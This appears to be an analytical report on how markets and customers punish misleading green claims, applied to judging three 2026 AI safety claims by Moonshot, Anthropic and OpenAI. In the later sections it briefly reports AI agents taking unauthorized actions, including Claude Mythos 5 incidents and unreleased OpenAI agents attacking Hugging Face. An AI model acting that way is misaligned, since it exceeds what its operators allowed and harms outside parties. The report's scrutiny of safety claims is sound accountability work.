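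A fall in one company's share price proves little. If this share typically moves 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the exposure, its movements over three days will typically add up to 1.5% × √3, or about 2.6%, so a fall of 2.8% could easily be chance. Averaging 100 independent cases would cut this noise to about 0.26%. Researchers also drop cases where something else important, such as an earnings report, happened at the same time.

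### The average accusation

*Greenwashing and market value of firms* (Xu, Tse and colleagues, 2025) studied news reports from around the world. *What drives stock market reactions to greenwashing?* (Dorfleitner, Eckberg and colleagues, 2025) covered only Europe, and *Restoring Trust in Sustainable Finance* (Schultz, Senn and van 't Klooster, 2024) covered only banks and asset managers.

| Study | Sample | Trading days counted | Average abnormal return |
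|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 121 news items about 68 companies, 2016–2021 | 7 | −1.38% |
| Schultz and colleagues | 90 events at 40 financial companies, 2021–2024 | 3 | −0.9% |
| Dorfleitner and colleagues | 296 accusations against 128 companies, 2018–2023 | 11 | +0.7%, not distinguishable from zero |

A much larger study, *Greenwashing* by Ongena, Akyildirim and colleagues (2024), found an average loss of 0.63% in market value. According to Klement's *The cost of greenwashing*, the study used more than 5,000 incidents in 12 developed stock markets. At that rate, a company worth $100 billion would lose $630 million, far more than most greenwashing fines.

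The typical loss is smaller than the average, though. The median in Xu and colleagues' sample was only −0.28%, so a few large falls account for much of the −1.38%. Xu and colleagues also found clear losses in Asia-Pacific markets, weaker evidence of losses in North America and no significant reaction in Europe. The European result fits Dorfleitner and colleagues' finding and that of *The financial impact of greenwashing controversies* (2023), by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, which found no systematic effect on the returns or valuations of large European companies.

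Investors don't seem to react much to how misleading a claim was. Dorfleitner and colleagues had four researchers rate the severity of each case. The ratings had no significant relationship with the share price, but accusations about compliance with rules did. Over 11 days, shares in companies facing those accusations did about 4 percentage points worse than shares in companies accused over their operations. Only about 22 of the 296 cases concerned compliance, and the researchers compared many subgroups, so the exact figure is uncertain.

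Schultz and colleagues found a similar pattern. Reports, protests, complaints and lawsuits had no significant effect on their own, but companies' shares fell 6.5% on average when a supervisory authority began an investigation. Shares in the asset manager DWS didn't react significantly when its former head of sustainability spoke out. They fell 17.0% over five days around the news that American and German regulators were investigating, and another 12.6% when investigators first raided its offices. The American fine that followed had no significant effect, presumably because investors already expected one.

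Schultz and colleagues conclude that investors care about greenwashing when they expect supervisors to act. But an investigation also makes the allegation seem more credible, so the fall could partly reflect investors changing their minds about whether DWS had misled people. Schultz and colleagues argue for stronger supervision, and the campaign group Finanzwende published their study. DWS alone probably accounts for much of the averages.

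### How much of Volkswagen's loss was reputation?

Volkswagen admitted on September 20, 2015 that it had cheated on emissions tests. Barth, Eckert and colleagues (2021), in *Spillover Effects from the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal*, calculated that Volkswagen's common shares had an abnormal return of −17% on the next trading day and −43% over the first 11 trading days. After 16 days the figure was back to −17%. A report could therefore truthfully give either loss, depending on the period it covered.

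Some of the fall reflected the fines and repairs that investors expected Volkswagen to pay for. Barth and colleagues estimated this direct loss as the €6.5 billion that the company set aside two days after its admission. They counted any abnormal loss beyond that as reputational, and by this measure the reputational loss was up to five times as large as the direct one.

But €6.5 billion was far too low. By May 2024 the scandal had cost Volkswagen more than €32 billion in fines, refits and legal costs (Claims Journal, 2024). The company's market value had fallen by €27.4 billion in the first five trading days. If investors had guessed the final bill correctly, expected costs alone could explain that entire fall. Nobody knows what they guessed, so damage to reputation could account for anywhere from most of the loss to almost none of it.

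If the loss mainly reflected expected penalties, *F* and *L* are largely the same money, and adding them to estimate deterrence counts it twice.

### Innocent rivals, or suspected ones

A scandal could help a company's rivals if its customers switch to them, or hurt them if buyers start to distrust the whole industry. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the Volkswagen scandal hurt other German carmakers in the United States. Buyers valued their vehicles $2,057 less on average, and their annual sales were 34.6% lower than they would otherwise have been. The researchers explain in INSEAD Knowledge that these figures come from a model of American vehicle sales, supported by evidence from internet searches and consumer sentiment.

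The effects on share prices were more mixed. Barth and colleagues found significant losses among European carmakers, but not among competitors worldwide. Jacobs and Singhal (2020), in *Shareholder Value Effects of the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal on the Automotive Ecosystem*, found that Volkswagen's direct suppliers lost 2.69% on average in the week after the scandal broke.

These rivals may not have been innocent. Barth and colleagues point out that almost all major carmakers later turned out to have at least some connection with irregular emissions, so investors who sold shares in other European carmakers may have guessed correctly that these companies were involved too.

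Spillovers weaken deterrence when the rivals are honest, because those rivals bear part of the penalty for another company's deception. Spillovers also give honest companies a reason to support outside checks that would let buyers distinguish them from dishonest ones. If one developer's false safety claim made the public distrust "AI companies" in general, a more careful developer would be in the same position as those carmakers.

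### What customers say and what they buy

In experiments, people who learn that a company has greenwashed tend to see it as hypocritical. Sales records are better evidence of what people will do, because changing brands can mean paying more or settling for a worse product, while giving a company a low rating requires no such sacrifice.

In *When guilt fades*, Valletta, Parrotta and colleagues (2026) summarize their research on new car registrations in 19 countries. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, sales of the models involved fell by roughly 50 to 60 percentage points more in countries with high environmental concern than in those with less. Within a year sales had largely recovered. Many buyers who avoided those models still bought from the company, choosing a Polo instead of a Golf, or a Škoda, which Volkswagen also owns.

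Smaller scandals can affect sales too. In *How Does ESG Shape Consumption?*, Houston, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied millions of purchases by American households and found that sales of affected products fell by 5% to 10% after bad news about a company's ESG record. They compared products bought by the same households in the same period, which rules out many other explanations. But the news covered all kinds of misconduct, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a misleading claim.

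Exposure may do more harm to companies with better reputations. A co-author of a 2022 study by Kassinis, Kay and colleagues says in an AmCham Greece article that greenwashing costs companies with a clean image about 9% of their sales, while customers expect it from "dirty" companies and mostly don't punish them for it. Xu and colleagues found that share prices fell more at companies with better ESG performance. Dorfleitner and colleagues found the opposite for accusations with direct financial consequences, where a good ESG score softened the fall, so a clean image doesn't consistently help or hurt. Where it does hurt, cleaner companies have another reason to keep quiet about what they do well.

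### Does exposure improve conduct?

Glavas, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2023), in *Greening the Greenwashers*, argue that a greenwashing scandal can push a company onto a better path. They propose four ways this could happen:

- Green advertising, even when misleading, makes people regard green behavior as normal.
- Critics hold the company to its own words, so it can't easily retreat. The researchers call this a ratchet effect.
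- An ambition that starts as mere talk inspires people to act on it.
- Regulators use the case to advance their wider environmental aims.

The researchers' main example is Volkswagen, which agreed in its American settlement to invest $2 billion in infrastructure for electric vehicles. This helped build one of the country's largest charging networks and, they argue, eased the company's shift to electric cars. However, a regulator required the investment, so the case is better evidence for the effect of enforcement than of embarrassment. The researchers chose examples to illustrate their argument and acknowledge that these may not be representative. They didn't test how often exposed companies improve.

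Companies can also back away from their commitments. The Royal Bank of Canada dropped its sustainable finance target, and several AI developers weakened their promises to pause dangerous work.

*Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib, 2024) uses a mathematical model to help explain when pressure improves a company's conduct and when it produces more advertising. Investors in the model can't see how green a company really is, so they rely on a rating agency's score. The company can raise its score by cutting pollution or by advertising. The score gradually moves back toward the company's true greenness as the agency investigates, and occasionally a scandal suddenly reveals part of the difference between the two.

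A much simpler version shows the main idea. Suppose each point on the score is worth $10 million to a company. Gaining *x* points through real improvement costs 5*x*² million dollars, while gaining *x* points through publicity costs only *x*² million. The company will spend on each until raising the score a little more would cost as much as it is worth, which gives it 1 point from improvement and 5 from publicity. If investors become twice as keen on green companies, each point is worth $20 million, and the company gains 2 points from improvement and 10 from publicity. The environment benefits, but the unsupported part of the score also doubles.

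Suppose investors also punish a company when a scandal reveals an inflated score, at an expected cost to the company of $4 million per unsupported point. At the original value of $10 million, the company would gain 3 points from publicity instead of 5. In the full model, the penalty also makes an overrated company cut more pollution, because real improvement narrows the gap that a scandal could reveal.

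In the model, the penalty reduces greenwashing, but whether a company greenwashes at all depends on how cheap publicity is compared with real improvement, how hard the truth is to discover, and how impatient the company is. Cartellier and colleagues also found that if investors judge each company only against the average, companies put less effort into both publicity and real improvement. They couldn't test the greenwashing predictions directly, because a company's true environmental value can't be observed.

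If the model applies to AI, customers and investors who reward safety could encourage both better safeguards and emptier claims. Publishing a reassuring article is much cheaper than securing a data center. The remedy would be to penalize companies whose empty claims are exposed, but it is doubtful that investors and customers do this.

### Can investors in AI react?

An event study needs a public share price with a long enough history. Schultz and colleagues, for example, used about three years of prices to make their predictions. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has a long enough history, and so does Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still private at the end of 2025, so none of them can yet have a full year of public prices.

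Alphabet and Meta are also difficult to study because both earn most of their money from advertising, so a revelation about AI safety would have to be very serious to stand out from everything else that moves their shares. Fortune's report on the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in April 2025, when President Trump's tariff announcements were moving the whole market by several percent a day. Researchers therefore can't tell from Alphabet's share price that week whether investors cared that the card was missing.

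Private companies have to raise money, which gives investors a chance to react. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that October. The criticism didn't stop investors, though we can't tell whether OpenAI would have got better terms without it.

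### An experiment on false claims about AI

In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) tested how customers react to a company that lies about using AI. They asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictional company and getting less coverage than they had hoped. The company claimed either that it used AI or that it didn't, and participants then learned whether the claim was true.

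People thought worse of an insurer that secretly used AI than of one that truthfully said it didn't, but no worse of one that falsely claimed to use AI than of one that really did. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla attribute the difference to people feeling more betrayed when a company hides its use of AI.

Each comparison changes both whether the insurer lied and whether it used AI, so another explanation is possible. Suppose people take off half a point for a lie and half a point for using AI to handle their insurance. The secret user then scores a full point below the honest non-user. The boaster loses half a point for lying but avoids the half-point deduction for using AI, so it scores the same as the honest user. People could therefore dislike both lies equally and still produce this result.

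The experiment didn't test safety claims, and it measured attitudes and intentions rather than purchases. A developer that hides a worrying test result may resemble the secret user, while one that exaggerates its safeguards may resemble the boaster. But a false boast about safeguards could put people in danger, unlike a false boast about using AI, so customers might be much less forgiving. In a direct test, participants would learn that a chatbot's maker had overstated its safeguards, then choose whether to spend their own money on that chatbot or a rival.

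### When buyers don't bear the risk

Investors' reactions may depend more on who was harmed than on how badly the company lied. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied British penalties for financial misconduct from 2001 to 2011. At the time, the authorities announced a case only when it was over, and private lawsuits rarely followed. Investors therefore learned about the misconduct and the size of the fine together, so there is much less guesswork than in the Volkswagen case.

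When misconduct harmed customers or investors, the company's reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. When it harmed outsiders, for instance through money laundering, the share price didn't react. People have little reason to stop dealing with a company because it cheated someone else.

Pollution mostly harms outsiders, and companies caught polluting also seem to suffer little reputational loss. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies' losses in market value were about the size of their legal penalties, with little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

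By this reasoning, customers should react strongly to a false claim that an AI agent won't delete their files, because the files are theirs. They should react much less to a false claim about safeguards against biological weapons, because they share that risk with billions of other people and cancelling a subscription would barely change it. Applying the British figures very loosely, a $1 million fine might come with a $9 million loss of reputation in the first case and almost none in the second.

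Some claims fall between these cases. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim was another company, but a business that uses such agents might fear being sued if they used its network to attack someone else. Laws that make developers or their customers pay for harm to outsiders would give buyers more reason to care about that harm.

Employees may respond to risks that customers ignore, since some chose their jobs because they worry about harm to the public. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, within weeks of leaving OpenAI, but a single departure doesn't measure the effect on a workforce. Measuring it would require comparing resignations and rejected job offers at a developer, before and after a safety revelation, with those at its rivals over the same months, and the companies hold most of those records.

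## Three AI safety claims judged step by step

Readers can't see most of a developer's internal records, but they can use public documents to judge some of its safety claims and identify which records they would need to judge the rest. This section applies the full procedure to three claims from late 2026: Moonshot's report that it had weakened a model's hacking skills, Anthropic's announcement of a training delay, and OpenAI's statement about the pace of its future releases. The steps are category, wording, omissions, conduct, outside assessment, baseline and possible penalty. The verdict on each claim is supported, misleading or not yet checkable.

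### Moonshot's cut in hacking skills

The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot aimed not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

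Moonshot measured the effect on its own benchmark, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The model gets a program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with the program's source code and a short hint. It has three attempts to use the flaw to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% | 19 |
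| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is an inference. All four percentages are possible on a test of 21 tasks, and below 200 tasks, only multiples of 21 could produce them. If there were 21 tasks, the model completed two fewer after the material was removed. Two equally skilled versions would show a drop at least that large about a third of the time, so it could be luck. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is much too large to be luck.

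The claim gives a number and a comparison, so it isn't vague. It may still involve a hidden trade-off, because a small reduction could distract readers from a large increase. "Cut its hacking skills" can mean that the model is worse at hacking than it would otherwise have been, which the scores support, or that it is worse than its predecessor, which they contradict.

Moonshot published the scores that show this, so it didn't hide the increase. It could also have made the result look better by saying, truthfully, that the removal doubled the share of tasks the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%.

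Moonshot measured the reduction against the right baseline, the same model trained with the material left in. Compared with K3, the new training would have added 57.2 percentage points, and removing the material cut that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The benefit may be smaller still against a persistent attacker. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, allowing six attempts instead of three would raise the scores to 99% with the material left in and 96% with it removed.

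Moonshot's conduct is harder to check. Maier notes that the company gave no information about its training data, so outsiders can't confirm what it removed. Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practices tasks. According to Maier, the model's hacking skills grew steadily as Moonshot expanded this stage. The company therefore reversed a small part of an increase its own training had caused.

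Outside tests help in judging the claim about the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested K3 in July 2026. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. According to NIST, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the leading US models completed 28.5.

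K3.1 Pro has since closed much of that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model, so the result supports Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro didn't extend the absolute frontier.

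But K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level in AISI's tests. The word "absolute" lets Moonshot compare its model with closed models whose developers can add filters, block users or withdraw access. Moonshot can't recall weights that people have downloaded. On its own benchmark, DeepSeek's open model did slightly better, which would make K3.1 Pro look less new, but that benchmark tests single flaws rather than long attacks on a network.

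A penalty for the claim seems unlikely because Moonshot published the figures that correct the wrong impression. China proposed export controls in October 2026 that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. Those rules would apply to dangerous capabilities whether or not the developer described them honestly.

The evidence supports the statement about the absolute frontier. Outsiders can't yet check the claimed reduction, because only Moonshot has the version trained with the cyberattack material. If Moonshot gave AISI both versions, a test with several hundred tasks could show whether the difference is real. AISI could also measure what it would cost to restore the lost skill by training the released model on public hacking material. If it cost a few hundred dollars, even a real reduction would offer little protection.

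### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which moves pretraining from November to January.

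Amodei's two main reasons for the delay were that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The full essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), argues for slowing down but rejects a complete pause, on the grounds that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great and safe development is possible.

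This claim needs two checks, one for each kind of decoupling. Anthropic might not have delayed the training, or the delay might not have made anyone safer.

The wording is good on the first point, because it gives the stage of training, a minimum length and the months involved. The baseline is weak, because a delay is real only relative to an earlier plan, and outsiders don't know what that plan was. If Anthropic had been waiting for new chips until January anyway, the delay would lack additionality. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can't rule it out from the announcement.

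News coverage adds little evidence because both accounts depend on Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports what Amodei wrote. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson had mentioned pretraining delays to Axios six days earlier.

The company's earlier conduct makes the delay easier to believe. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks after two incidents that included unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams and had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs. Those details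 also came from Anthropic, but the engineers would have known if they were false.

Anthropic would also take a legal risk by inventing a delay. It sold shares to the public in 2026, and investors could reasonably care when its next model will be ready. A false date would be a precise statement that company records could contradict, but Amodei's description of the delay as "very substantial" is probably puffery.

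So the delay is probably real, but it can't be checked yet. Checking it would require a training schedule from before the decision and the date when pretraining actually starts. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have roughly the same access as employees. They could compare the two dates and publish the answer without revealing anything about how the model works.

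### What six weeks buys

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the effect of the delay, during which Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. At that rate, each day of delay postpones those capabilities by between one and two hours.

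Lifland compares this with a waiting period, during which a developer can't use a new model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period, and Amodei has proposed an industry-wide rule of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Modelled median postponement |
|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period for new models | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
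| 60–90-day waiting period for new models | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5–5 months |

The comparison puts the pretraining delay at a slight disadvantage because the delay happens once, while the model applies the waiting periods repeatedly as AI improves. Lifland also warns that the estimates for the longer waiting period are very uncertain. The AI Futures Project isn't neutral either, since it wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. But it said its own estimate was probably too low, which a group trying to make Anthropic look bad would have had little reason to do.

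Amodei's "very substantial" is relative to a different baseline, the gap between competitors. According to the essay, leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. The delay can therefore seriously weaken Anthropic's competitive position and still do very little to postpone dangerous AI. A reader who took "very substantial" to mean that the danger would arrive six weeks later would be misled.

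Still, the estimate doesn't show that the delay will fail. Anthropic's main stated aim was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of work could do that even if dangerous capabilities arrived only two days later. A more important omission is that the announcement doesn't define the "higher standard of alignment and security" the company has to meet, or explain what will happen if Anthropic hasn't met it by January. In the earlier pause, the reassigned teams at least had criteria for going back to work.

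Therefore, no one can yet check whether the delay achieves its aim. Before-and-after tests would help most. An outside team could try to steal a decoy file protected in the same way as the model's weights, once with the November defenses and once with the January ones. To test alignment, evaluators could compare how often the new model and its predecessor take unauthorized actions, although Anthropic would have to train the new model first.

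### OpenAI's slower releases

The third claim came in response to criticism. Mills reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe that their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They have seen things that outsiders can't, but their accounts don't show how many of the companies' employees agree. Some of them think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models.

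An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios the company had adopted new safety requirements that "could slow the pace of model releases". The wording is Mills' paraphrase, so the spokesperson may have said something more precise.

The statement combines a claim about the present with a prediction. A dated copy of the requirements would settle whether OpenAI has adopted them. The prediction is much weaker because the word "could" makes it impossible to prove false. It is consistent with OpenAI releasing its next model either early or late.

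A reader of the article also can't tell whether the new requirements cover internal use of models as well as releases. The employees' concerns include models that are hard to control inside the companies, and Mills points out that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A rule that only delayed releases wouldn't have prevented that attack.

OpenAI's record gives reasons for both trust and doubt. Axios reported in September that both companies were taking measures such as releasing models to selected partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training, though neither was stopping. However, OpenAI released three models without the risk tiers it had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework. The company says it complied with the law, but the episode is a good reason to read the requirements themselves, not just a description of them.

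Two steps, outside evaluation and comparison with a baseline, have to wait. Outside evaluators could assess whether OpenAI follows the requirements, and the six from Apollo Research might be able to if their disputed terms allow it. A baseline becomes useful only when someone claims a slowdown of a particular length. Even then, a longer gap between releases wouldn't be enough to support the claim, because technical trouble or a chip shortage could also cause one.

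OpenAI is very unlikely to face a penalty for the prediction, because nothing could show it to be false. The statement that the requirements exist carries more legal risk. OpenAI could make that statement much stronger by putting the requirements in the safety framework it must publish and follow under California's SB 53. The state could then seek a fine if OpenAI released a model without meeting them.

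The verdict on both parts is "not yet checkable." The text of the requirements would change the verdict on the first part if it included the date of adoption, and would make the second part checkable if it specified when a release has to wait and who can overrule that decision.

### Anthropic's reply in the same article

Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. This answers the employees' concern more directly than OpenAI's reported reply, because it covers models the public never sees. But it is an argument about where the risk lies, and it doesn't show that Anthropic has the risk under control.

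The spokesperson added that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The word "may" has the same weakness as OpenAI's "could", and it fits the current policy, in which the company promises only to consider a pause.

The difference is that Anthropic also mentioned something it had already done, the pretraining delay. If evaluators confirm the delay, they will have shown that the company slowed down at least once to its own disadvantage. That would support the statement as a description of past conduct, but readers still couldn't use it to predict the company's next decision. They could if Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to name a test result at which it must stop training, whatever its competitors do.
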